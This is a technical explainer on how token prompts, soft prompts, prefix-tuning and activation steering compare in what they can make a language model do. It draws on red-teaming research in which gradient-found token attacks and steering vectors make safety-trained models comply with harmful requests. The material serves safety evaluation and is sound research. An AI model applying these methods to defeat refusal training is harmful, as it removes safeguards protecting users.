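# The expressive power of activation edits, soft prompts and token attacks on language models

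## What can each kind of attacker change in a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Ordinary users control only the text that goes in. People who run a model on their own machines can also feed it vectors that correspond to no text, or overwrite its intermediate results while it computes. Safety researchers attack models in all three ways, often to find out whether a model that normally refuses harmful requests can still produce harmful answers. The three kinds of attack differ in expressive power, meaning what each can make a given model do, regardless of how hard the right attack is to find.

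The comparison holds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed, so it excludes fine-tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes the weights, from prompting, which changes the input, and steering, which changes the model's internal computation.

### One prompt on its way through the model

Our example is the prompt "The capital of France is", given to gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the model's dimensions. Like most current language models, it is a decoder-only transformer, a stack of identical layers that extends a text from left to right.

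A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. Suppose it cuts this prompt into five tokens, one per word. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 2,880 numbers, in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The table holds about 579 million numbers, all fixed after training.

The five embeddings start five residual streams, one per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each of the 24 layers in gpt-oss-20b computes an output from the current streams and adds it to them. That output stays in the streams unless a later layer's output cancels it. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer.

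Information moves between positions in the attention step. Every layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each head, the model multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ then gives position $j$ the weight

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

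where $d$ is the length of a key, and the head passes on the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$. (This is the standard form; gpt-oss adds one learned term to the denominator.) At the position of "is", for example, some head might put most of its weight on "France" and bring information about the country over from there. The sums stop at $i$, so a position never draws on anything to its right. Whoever controls the early positions can influence everything after them. The rest of the layer, a small network known as the MLP, works on each position alone.

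After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token, presumably "Paris", appends it as the sixth position and runs the model again. The keys and values of the first five positions stay the same on the second run, so the software stores and reuses them.

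Other models have similar proportions. *VASAE* (2026), an interpretability paper, lists the sizes of two models it uses as test cases. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

### Where each attacker acts

A token prompt acts at the start of this path. The attacker chooses the input tokens, but in a chat product only some of them. The chat format of gpt-oss wraps every message in special tokens that mark its author and boundaries, and the developer's instructions occupy positions that the user can't edit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that all this forms a single sequence inside the transformer, with no separation between system prompt, user input and response.

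The attacker's tokens needn't make sense to a human reader. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) traces the automatic search for effective token sequences back to AutoPrompt, which used gradients at the embedding layer to choose which tokens to swap. A gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly. In 2023, Zou and colleagues extended AutoPrompt into the greedy coordinate gradient method and used it to attack models with safety training.

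A soft prompt supplies input vectors directly instead of looking them up in the embedding table. A token selects one of 201,088 points in a space of 2,880 dimensions, whereas each vector in a soft prompt can be any point in that space, up to rounding. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a block of vectors in front of the embedded input, froze the model, and trained only those vectors. They did this to reduce the number of parameters needed for each task, from 11 billion for a separately fine-tuned copy of their largest model to 20,480 for a soft prompt of five vectors.

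*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) came a few months earlier. The method sets the vectors at the prompt positions in every layer, not only at the input, and stores them as keys and values. Later positions attend to this prefix exactly as they attend to real tokens, but it isn't computed from any text. Li and Liang argued that freely chosen embeddings are strictly more expressive than real words and less expressive than freely chosen vectors at every layer.

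Steering works on the positions of the text itself. In the method of Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, known as activation addition, the experimenter runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ at one layer. The difference between them is the steering vector. While the model processes some other prompt, the experimenter adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

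$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Turner and colleagues added the steering vector at a few token positions. Many later experiments add it at every position, including those of the tokens the model generates. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering this way: $\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v$, where $s_i$ is the current token, $F$ is the model's own computation up to the chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. The formula is recursive, so each edited activation affects the ones after it, and the effect of a small edit can accumulate over a long answer. The idea of steering has roots in earlier work on image generation, where researchers found directions in a network's internal space that control attributes such as a smile.

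A steering vector is a narrow special case of an activation edit, which is any change to activations during the forward pass (one run of the model from input to probabilities). An edit may use a different vector at every layer and position, or depend on the request. Researchers usually impose a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the edit and the layers and positions it may change.

The dimensions of gpt-oss-20b give a rough idea of how much each attacker gets to choose.

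| Attack | What the attacker sets | Freedom in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Token prompt | the token at each controlled position | one of 201,088 per position, about 17.6 bits |
| Soft prompt | the input vector at each prompt position | 2,880 numbers per position |
| Prefix-tuning | keys and values at each prompt position, in all layers | 24,576 numbers per position |
| Steering vector | one vector, reused at chosen layers and positions | 2,880 numbers in total |
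| General activation edit | activations at any layer and position, within the budget | up to 69,120 numbers per position |

These counts measure the attacker's choices, not their effects. Many settings may lead to the same output, and a model may be insensitive to most directions in which an attacker can push it.

### Who has this access

White-box access means access to a model's weights and activations, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the model's owner typically has white-box access. If the model is open-weight, so does anyone with suitable hardware, and gpt-oss-20b can run with as little as 16 GB of memory. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it cannot revoke access or add safeguards after releasing such a model.

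With closed models, even professional evaluators often get only a black-box interface, at the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports. A survey, *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024), attributes a relative stagnation in soft-prompt research to inaccessible parameters. The transformer architecture does not require these restrictions. Petrov and colleagues mention proposals that commercial services accept prefixes in place of prompts. A company that did so would give its customers a much stronger kind of input.

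"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to internals, such as input embeddings, activations or output probabilities. *AI Forensics* uses it for access to logs, system prompts and configuration, but not to internals.

It also helps to distinguish an attacker's knowledge from their capabilities, as the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) does. The greedy coordinate gradient method needs the weights of some model to compute gradients, but it produces an ordinary token sequence that a user with no special access could type in. The sequence therefore counts as a token attack, however it was found. An activation edit needs white-box access when it is used.

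### Four meanings of "the same behaviour"

Suppose one person edits the activations of gpt-oss-20b so that it completes the prompt about France with "Rome", and another claims that a cleverly worded prompt does the same thing. That claim could mean at least four things.

On the strictest reading, the prompt produces the same vectors as the edited run at the layer in question. Mishra and colleagues apply this standard when they ask whether any prompt can reproduce a steered activation. A weaker claim is that the output distributions match, so that all 201,088 probabilities agree. A still weaker claim is that the two runs produce exactly the same text. Under greedy decoding, this requires only that the same token be the most probable at every step, so "Rome" could have a probability of 0.4 in one run and 0.99 in the other.

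Under the loosest reading, both runs only need to give the same kind of output, so "Rome", "It's Rome" and "Rome, of course" would all count. Researchers have to define each kind with a word list, a classifier or a second language model. Turner and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score whether steered text was about the intended topic, and used a trained classifier for sentiment. Safety work usually separates refusing a harmful request from complying with it. The attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack works, also counts outputs by kind.

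If two runs match in a stricter sense, they also match in the looser ones, provided "internal state" is defined carefully. If two runs have identical activations at every position of some layer, and nobody edits anything above it, the remaining layers perform the same computation on the same numbers, so the next-token probabilities are the same. Matching activations at a single position guarantee this only at the last position after the last layer, and only for one token. Later tokens also depend on the stored keys and values of the lower layers, which may still differ. If the probabilities agree at every step, the greedy text is the same, and so is the kind of output.

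A prompt that has the same effect on behavior as steering doesn't necessarily produce the same activations. Mishra and colleagues gave a small Llama model many demonstrations of compliance followed by a harmful request. With 32 or 64 demonstrations, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were without any demonstrations. Text may therefore be able to reproduce steering's effect on compliance but not its effect on internal states, even in the same model and on the same request.

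### What is reachable and what a search can find

The reachable set makes the comparison precise. Fix a model and a request $x$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be everything a given kind of attacker may do, for instance all token prompts of at most ten tokens. The reachable set is

$$R_{\mathcal{A}}(x) = \{\, f(x, a) : a \in \mathcal{A} \,\}$$

where $f$ returns either the internal state or the output, depending on which sense of "same" is at stake. Bhargava and colleagues define the version for exact text. An output is reachable from a given starting text if some sequence of control tokens leads the model to generate it, with greedy decoding to remove chance. They exclude the trivial case in which the controller simply writes out the desired answer. Because nobody can check every starting text and every output, they also propose a statistical version: a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset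 if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target outputs lie beyond the reach of prompts of up to $k$ tokens.

A target can belong to the reachable set even if no one has found an attack that reaches it. Finding an attack proves that its target is reachable, but failing to find one proves very little, since ten free positions in gpt-oss-20b already allow about $10^{53}$ token sequences. Bhargava and colleagues therefore treat their search results as a lower bound on the reachable set and derive upper bounds mathematically.

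*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) examines whether the automatic attacks of the time had little success against chat models because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. The paper tests the attacks on cases where brute force had already shown that a working prompt existed. An attack that fails on such a case is a poor search method, so its failures elsewhere are weak evidence that a model is robust.

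When a soft prompt succeeds where token prompts failed, the target may be unreachable with tokens, or the search may have missed a token prompt that works. Success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Token search is harder because an attacker can adjust a vector gradually along a gradient but can only jump from one token to another. Li and Liang gave the difficulty of this discrete search as a reason for moving to continuous prefixes.

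## Why would internal edits bound soft prompts and token prompts?

Anyone who can edit a model's activations freely can imitate anyone who can only choose its input. If so, a model that behaves well under every permitted edit also behaves well under every prompt. In terms of reachable sets, for any request $x$,

$$R_{\text{token}}(x) \subseteq R_{\text{soft}}(x) \subseteq R_{\text{prefix}}(x) \subseteq R_{\text{edit}}(x)$$

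Petrov and colleagues prove the first two inclusions in a few lines, and the third follows from the definition of an activation edit. The hard part is deciding which edits to permit. The attacker must be able to edit enough for all three inclusions to hold, but if the attacker can edit anything, we learn nothing about the model from them.

### From a token to an edit

Someone with soft-prompt access can reproduce the effect of any token prompt $S_1, \dots, S_n$ placed before a request by setting each soft-prompt vector $s_i$ to the embedding of $S_i$. The input vectors are then the same, so all the activations and outputs are too.

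To turn a soft prompt into a prefix, run the model on the soft prompt and record the vector that enters each layer at each prompt position. Those recordings are the prefix. The tokens of the request now find the same keys and values at the prompt positions, in every layer, as they would have found with the soft prompt. One recording works for all requests, because positions at the front never draw on anything to their right. (If the prompt comes after other text, such as a developer's instructions, the recording depends on that text and the attacker has to redo it whenever the text changes.)

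We can turn a prefix into an edit by placing $n$ arbitrary tokens in front of the request and, before every layer, overwriting the residual stream at their positions with the prefix vectors.

Neither of the first two steps works in reverse. The embedding table has finitely many rows, so most soft prompts correspond to no token prompt. Soft prompts can also produce outputs that token prompts of the same length cannot. Under greedy decoding, a single token at the start of an empty context can lead LLaMA-7B to at most 32,000 continuations, one for each token in its vocabulary, but Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 by varying one free vector. A longer token prompt might still produce some of the additional continuations.

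A soft prompt sets only the input vectors, and the model computes the deeper vectors from them. In gpt-oss-20b, the 2,880 numbers that enter at one position determine all 69,120 numbers that enter the 24 layers there, given the positions before it. A prefix can set all 69,120 independently, and almost none of those settings match what the model would have computed from any input.

That difference is in the internal states and does not necessarily change the output. For example, if a model's later tokens put no attention weight on the prompt positions, token prompts, soft prompts and prefixes would all have the same reachable set, with exactly one output per request.

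### How much the edit has to cover

The last step of the proof edits every layer, but most experiments edit only one. Suppose the attacker overwrites the reserved positions only after layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, with the activations the real prompt would have produced there. From layer 13 onwards, the request's tokens attend to the right keys and values at those positions. But in layers 1 to 12 they attended to the keys and values of the filler tokens, so their own activations are wrong, and the edit doesn't correct them. Every newly generated token has the same problem.

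The attacker could fix this by also overwriting the activations at the request's positions after layer 12, and then at each generated token, so that the upper layers repeat the prompted run's computation exactly. But this edit is different for every request and continuation, so the attacker would in effect have to run the prompted model separately and copy its activations. Without reserved positions, even that isn't enough, because the upper layers in the prompted run keep attending to the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) note that their own single-layer edits can fully replicate a prompt only if it has no further effect in later layers.

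A single steering vector is much less expressive. It can reproduce a prompt's effect at a layer only if the prompt shifts the activations at every position by the same vector. Heyman and Vandeputte measured these shifts and found that real prompts don't do this.

A perturbation budget causes a similar gap. Edits within the budget can reproduce a prompt's effect only if the budget is at least as large as the shift the prompt causes in the activations. If an evaluator proved that no edit within a small budget makes a model comply with a harmful request, the proof would cover only prompts whose shifts fit within that budget. Prompts that cause larger shifts might still make the model comply.

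### When the bound is true but empty

Without a budget, an attacker can replace an activation with any vector. After the last layer, the model scores each token $t$ with the dot product $u_t \cdot h$, where $u_t$ is a fixed output vector and $h$ is the final activation. For example, a toy model with two-dimensional activations might have $u_{\text{Paris}} = (1,0)$ and $u_{\text{Rome}} = (0,1)$. If the model computes $h = (3,1)$, "Paris" scores 3 and "Rome" scores 1, so the model outputs "Paris". If an attacker overwrites $h$ with $(1,3)$, the model outputs "Rome" instead.

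This works for nearly every token in a real vocabulary. The exceptions are tokens whose output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, because their logit can never exceed the largest logit among those other tokens. By rewriting $h$ at every step, the attacker can make the model produce almost any text of any length.

The inclusions still hold, but the largest set now contains almost everything, and it would even if all 24 layers had random weights and only the output vectors kept their trained values. Bhargava and colleagues excluded the corresponding trivial case for prompts, in which the controller writes out the answer.

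Limiting the size of the edits is the obvious remedy. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyse what happens as a steering vector grows. They add vectors of length 1, multiplied by a strength $c$, at several layers, and define a behaviour score $B$ as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. Their first theorem is

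$$B(c) \ge \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda\, c + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big)$$

where $B_0$ is the score without steering, $\lambda$ relates the strength to the size of the resulting change in the last layer, and $\Delta$ measures how clearly that change separates aligned from misaligned answers. Take a model that gives an aligned answer a quarter of the time, so $B_0 = -0.5$, and let $\Delta\lambda = 1$. At strength 1 the bound guarantees a score of 0.42, or 71% aligned answers, and at strength 2.5 it guarantees 98%. With enough strength, the guarantee comes as close to 100% as one likes, for any prompt that meets the theorem's assumption. The same reasoning works for undesired behaviour, and Wolf and colleagues also steered the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2 13B towards complying with harmful instructions and agreeing with racist statements.

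Most of the theorem's guarantee comes from the strong assumption that the steering vectors add up to a change in the last layer that separates the two kinds of answer.

Steering also damages unrelated abilities. For a question that has nothing to do with the behaviour, Wolf and colleagues treat the change in the last layer as random noise on the scores of the most probable tokens. If the model originally gives the correct answer with probability $P_0$, then with high probability over this noise

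$$P(c) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2 c^2\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $\beta$ depends on the question, $\epsilon$ is the probability left over for less likely tokens, and $\alpha$ is a slack factor between 0 and 1. To see the shape of the curve, set $\alpha(1-\epsilon)$ to 1, $P_0$ to 0.6 and $\lambda\sigma\beta$ to 0.5. The ceiling falls from 0.60 to 0.57 at strength 1, to 0.46 at strength 2.5 and to 0.10 at strength 10. Near zero the loss grows with the square of the strength while the behaviour changes roughly in proportion to it, so a small edit buys a lot of control for little damage.

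In experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of every behaviour score without a large drop in accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The curves had the predicted shapes, but fitting the behaviour curves required values of $\Delta\lambda$ between 0.5 and 3, higher than the 0.1 to 0.4 measured directly.

An evaluator could therefore limit edits to strengths at which the model still answers ordinary questions correctly, which would rule out the crudest overwriting. But neither theorem guarantees that every prompt's effect fits within such a limit. If some prompts shift the activations as far as a crude overwrite does, a limit on size alone can't exclude the overwrite without also excluding those prompts' effects.

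### Editing one token instead of adding another

The proof of the inclusions used reserved positions for the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that, within a single attention head, an attacker who only edits an existing token can have exactly the same effect as one who adds a prompt token.

Fix a head and a position that reads from the context with query $q$. Every visible token has an unnormalised weight $a = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$, the numerator in the attention formula. Let $t$ be the last token of the input, $p$ the prompt token to add, and let the remaining tokens have total weight $a_o$ and weighted average value $v_o$. With $p$ added, the head outputs

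$$\frac{a_o v_o + a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_o + a_t + a_p}$$

If the attacker instead edits $t$ so that it has weight $a'$ and value $v'$, the output is $(a_o v_o + a' v')/(a_o + a')$. The two are equal if

$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

So the edited token needs the combined weight of the two tokens and the attention-weighted average of their values.

For example, let $a_o = 2$, $a_t = 1$ and $a_p = 3$, with values $v_o = (1,0)$, $v_t = (0,2)$ and $v_p = (4,2)$. With the prompt token, the head outputs $(14,8)/6$, or about $(2.33, 1.33)$. Without it, the head gives the same output if the edited token has weight 4 and value $(3,2)$, since $\big(2 \cdot (1,0) + 4 \cdot (3,2)\big)/6 = (14,8)/6$.

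However, the attacker can't set the weight and the value separately, because the model computes both from one activation $h_t$, using the matrices $W_K$ for keys and $W_V$ for values. Moving $h_t$ three quarters of the way towards $h_p$ gives exactly the right value, because $W_V$ is linear. But raising the weight from 1 to 4 requires increasing the attention score by $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, and this move adds only $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.824$. The edit must also add the remaining 0.562 without changing the value.

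Zhu and Zhu therefore assume that there is a direction $z$ with $W_V z = 0$ and $q \cdot W_K z \neq 0$. Moving along $z$ changes the score but not the value, since $z$ lies in the null space of $W_V$ (the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero). The complete edit is

$$\delta = \frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}(h_p - h_t) + \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\ln\frac{a_t+a_p}{a_t} - \frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}\, q \cdot W_K(h_p-h_t)}{q \cdot W_K z}\; z$$

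The assumption is mild because only one direction in the null space of each head's value matrix has to affect the score. In gpt-oss-20b, that matrix turns 2,880 numbers into 64, so its null space has at least 2,816 dimensions.

#### What happens when the query changes

The edit $\delta$ is exact for one query, but a model generates many tokens, each with its own query. The edit stays exact for another query if the weight of $p$ relative to $t$ and the factor by which the edit multiplies the weight of $t$ both stay the same. Each of these ratios depends only on the query's component along one direction, so a 64-dimensional query can change in 62 or 63 dimensions while the edit stays exact.

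Outside that set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. A slightly simplified form of Zhu and Zhu's bound is

$$\|o_{\text{edit}} - o_{\text{prompt}}\| \le \min\left\{D,\ \tfrac{D}{4}(2\epsilon_k + \epsilon_r)\right\}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and $\epsilon_k$ and $\epsilon_r$ are the changes in the logarithms of the two ratios. In the example, suppose a new query lowers the weight of $p$ from 3 to 1 and leaves everything else alone. The prompted output becomes $(1.5, 1)$. The edited token still has weight 4 and value $(3,2)$, so its output stays at $(2.33, 1.33)$, an error of 0.90. The bound allows 2.20.

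The construction is much the same with several prompt tokens, or with several edited tokens that all receive the same $\delta$. As a group, the edited tokens must match the total weight and average value of themselves and the prompt combined, under the same null-space condition. However, the construction is less tolerant of new queries, because each additional token can introduce an independent key direction along which the query must not move. With 64 independent directions, a 64-dimensional query cannot move at all. The factor in the error bound also rises from 2 to 9. In Zhu and Zhu's test on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the errors grew with the distance from the matching set and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

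#### From one head to a whole model

The derivation assumes that the query and all other activations stay fixed. In a real model, an added token also changes the activations of later tokens in lower layers, so the queries and keys in higher layers already differ between the two runs. The derivation also leaves out positional encoding and normalisation, although the measurements on OLMo include both.

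Even within one layer, all heads take the same edited activation as input, but matching each head's output may require a different $\delta$. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head layer in which either head can be matched separately but no single edit matches both. Each head's target output is about $-0.42$. Matching both would require the two coordinates of the edited activation to be equal, but when they are equal, neither output can go below $-0.37$. In other layers, the heads' errors cancel when the layer adds up their outputs, so the layer's output can match even if no individual head's does.

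The result gives a local version of the last inclusion that needs no reserved positions. Extending it to a whole model would require at least a separate edit for each layer, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that such edits always exist.

### A short edit can have a long effect

A prompt affects later tokens only through the context they attend to, whereas most steering methods add their vector again at every generated token. This difference led Zhu and Zhu to try Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens. The method is unrelated to prefix-tuning.

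If attention weights stayed constant, a brief edit could replace a longer one by being stronger. Adding $\lambda\delta$ at a set of positions would have the same effect on a head as adding $\beta\delta$ at one of them, where $\beta$ is $\lambda$ times the set's total attention weight divided by that position's weight. For example, if two positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, editing only the first takes four times the strength of editing both.

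Zhu and Zhu compared one-token, five-token and continuous steering on four models and five tasks, including refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment and the formatting of final answers. The short edits often kept much of the control of continuous steering and reduced accuracy on exam questions less. In one example, an edit at a single position led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Short edits also influenced how models formatted a final answer, even after a long stretch of reasoning. The experiments don't show whether the effect persists through the stored activations or through the generated text, which becomes part of the model's context.

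Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting answers in a box. Steering did better on refusals and on writing the answer in plain text, which goes against these models' apparent tendency to box mathematical answers. The prompts were simple instructions of one or two sentences, though, and more careful ones might have narrowed the difference.

### Why prompting often beats steering

Prompting beat steering in the standard benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), although one might expect the reverse if edits include prompts. *AxBench* tested how well each method could make two Gemma-2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. Each test set had 500 concepts. A second language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.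 The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that mentions the bridge repeatedly but ignores the instruction gets 0.

Prompting outperformed every steering method they tested. The table gives their scores for edits at layer 20 and Heyman and Vandeputte's later results for edits at every layer.

| Method | Layers edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | 0.731 | 1.075 |
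| Difference of mean activations | one | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | one | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate prompting | all | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-specific edits trained to imitate prompting | all | 0.871 | 1.120 |

This doesn't contradict the inclusions, which compare the best possible edit with the best possible prompt and require edits that can vary across layers and positions. Wu and colleagues tested edits along one direction at one layer, which they estimated from at most 144 examples per concept. Such edits can't generally reproduce the effects of prompts, so they aren't guaranteed to do as well.

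Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the cause by treating a prompt as an edit to the activations. They had a model write an answer with a steering instruction in its prompt, then ran it over the same answer without the instruction. The difference in activations at each token is, in effect, the prompt's edit. When the instruction told Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and they saw the same pattern with other traits and models. A constant steering vector makes the same edit at every token, including those where the prompt would have changed almost nothing.

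Their alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement, varies the strength from token to token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is an overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are trained to predict from the current activation how much steering the token needs. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) In the most direct version, training minimises the squared difference between the edited activations and the prompted ones. Applied at every layer, this version beat prompting on both Gemma models, but it made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant.

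Varying the strength by token explains only part of the improvement. At a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, it made no difference: constant and token-specific edits trained to imitate prompting scored 0.903 and 0.900. Editing all layers raised the scores to 1.053 and 1.120. Editing more layers also helped in a test on personality traits. With answers as coherent as those from prompting, token-specific edits at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B reached a trait score of 66.8, compared with 91.5 for prompting and 95.8 for constant vectors at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant edit to the appropriate tokens. The number of layers seems to matter at least as much as the choice of tokens, which fits the coverage requirement in the inclusion proof.

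Better vectors help too. Many steering directions come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. These directions did badly in the original benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought them close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, by using labelled examples to choose the features. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces another method and reports gains of 48 to 70% on AxBench over the strongest competing activation methods it tested. Prompting still scored higher on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

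The ranking therefore depends partly on the task, and AxBench covers a narrow range. Its concepts come from autoencoder features, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises as often very fine-grained and not organised by domain. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. AxBench could therefore miss the loss of knowledge that Wolf and colleagues measured.

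An edit can withstand adversarial text better than an instruction in the prompt can. Zhengxuan Wu (2025) reports in *On representation steering* that a trained steering method kept a concept suppressed under adversarial prompts that defeated an instruction to suppress it. However, Wu found that steering still lagged behind prompting on the *AxBench* benchmark at the time.

Simple edits have more trouble with detailed instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested formatting instructions, and on Gemma-2-9B prompting achieved 85.7% compliance, compared with 71.9% for their best edit. The best edit beat prompting on two of the four models, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single steering vector for "use sections" can't specify that number. Putting the instruction in the prompt and also applying a token-specific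 edit at one layer worked better than either alone, raising compliance on Gemma-2-9B to 93.1%.

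## How much more output can continuous inputs control than tokens?

Under greedy decoding each prompt has exactly one continuation, so an attacker can't produce more continuations than there are prompts to choose from. An attacker who controls $n$ positions and has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write $V^n$ prompts. There are $V^N$ strings of $N$ tokens, so if $N$ is larger than $n$, the attacker can reach at most one in $V^{N-n}$ of them. In gpt-oss-20b, an attacker who controls five tokens can reach at most one in 201,088 of the possible six-token answers, whatever the model's weights and however good the search.

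Real models fall short of the limit because different prompts can have the same continuation. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as the only input and got 24,426 distinct completions. With one free vector, they found 46,812 ten-token sequences, which is a lower bound on the total.

Random sampling doesn't help the attacker much. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that a string greedy decoding can't reach never has more than a 50% chance of being sampled. If it did, each of its tokens would have more than a 50% chance given the tokens before it, and greedy decoding would pick them all.

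The limit applies to arbitrary strings. A four-token prompt might well make a model output a famous speech of several hundred tokens, but this works only for the few texts the model has learned. The obvious prompt for an arbitrary string is a request to repeat it, followed by the string itself, which takes slightly more than one input token per output token. The counting argument implies that no prompt can be much shorter than this for most strings.

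### A vector that works as a lookup table

A vector can hold far more information than a token, but this helps an attacker only if the model can make use of it. Petrov and colleagues prove that some transformers can. Their first construction has one attention layer with two heads, followed by a three-layer MLP. Its embeddings have $N$ numbers, one for each token of the output. To get the output $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$, the attacker supplies the single vector

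$$s = \left(\frac{Y_1 - 1}{V}, \dots, \frac{Y_N - 1}{V}\right)$$

For example, with a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector $(0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.1)$ makes the model write tokens 3, 1, 4 and 2. At each step, the model looks up the vector's entry for the current position and outputs the matching token. One vector can therefore select any of $V^N$ outputs, while one token can select only one of $V$.

The second construction fixes the model's replies to a user in advance. Suppose the user types one token and the model replies with one token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign a reply to every possible message. If the vocabulary has three tokens, there are 27 such maps, and an attacker who controls one token in front of the user's message can choose among at most three. Petrov and colleagues build a transformer in which an attacker who controls one vector instead can choose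 any of the 27. The vector lists the replies as $(m(1)/V, \dots, m(V)/V)$, where $m(i)$ is the reply to token $i$. Longer replies need a longer soft prompt, and longer messages need a deeper model.

Petrov and colleagues set the weights of both models by hand so that they would use the vector as a table. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such weights. The second construction also needs very wide embeddings, with one number per vocabulary token. For gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary, that would be 201,088 numbers, while the model's actual embeddings have 2,880. The theorems show that the transformer architecture allows this much control, but they don't establish how much control an attacker has over a trained model, where prefixes also face structural limits.

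### How many tokens one vector controls in trained models

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much more output continuous inputs can control than tokens. The experiments used eight small models from 2023, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort drew one random sequence of tokens as the context and another as the target, then used gradients to adjust the vectors of the first $a$ context tokens, for up to 300 steps, so that the model would continue the context with the target. In the standard runs, the attacker could adjust the vectors of all the context tokens.

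Fort calls these activation attacks, but all the detailed experiments change the vectors immediately after the embedding layer, with no limit on the size of the change. This is the same as choosing the embedding vectors freely, so the attacks are soft prompts. These experiments don't measure what an attacker could do by editing deeper layers.

In one demonstration, Fort gave a model the context "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for "A" made the model continue with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it reproduce a 40-token passage of a poem.

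For each attack, Fort recorded the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly. This share is close to 1 for short targets and falls towards 0 for long ones. Fort fitted a curve to the results and defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which the share is 50%. Across different numbers of attacked vectors, the results roughly followed

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

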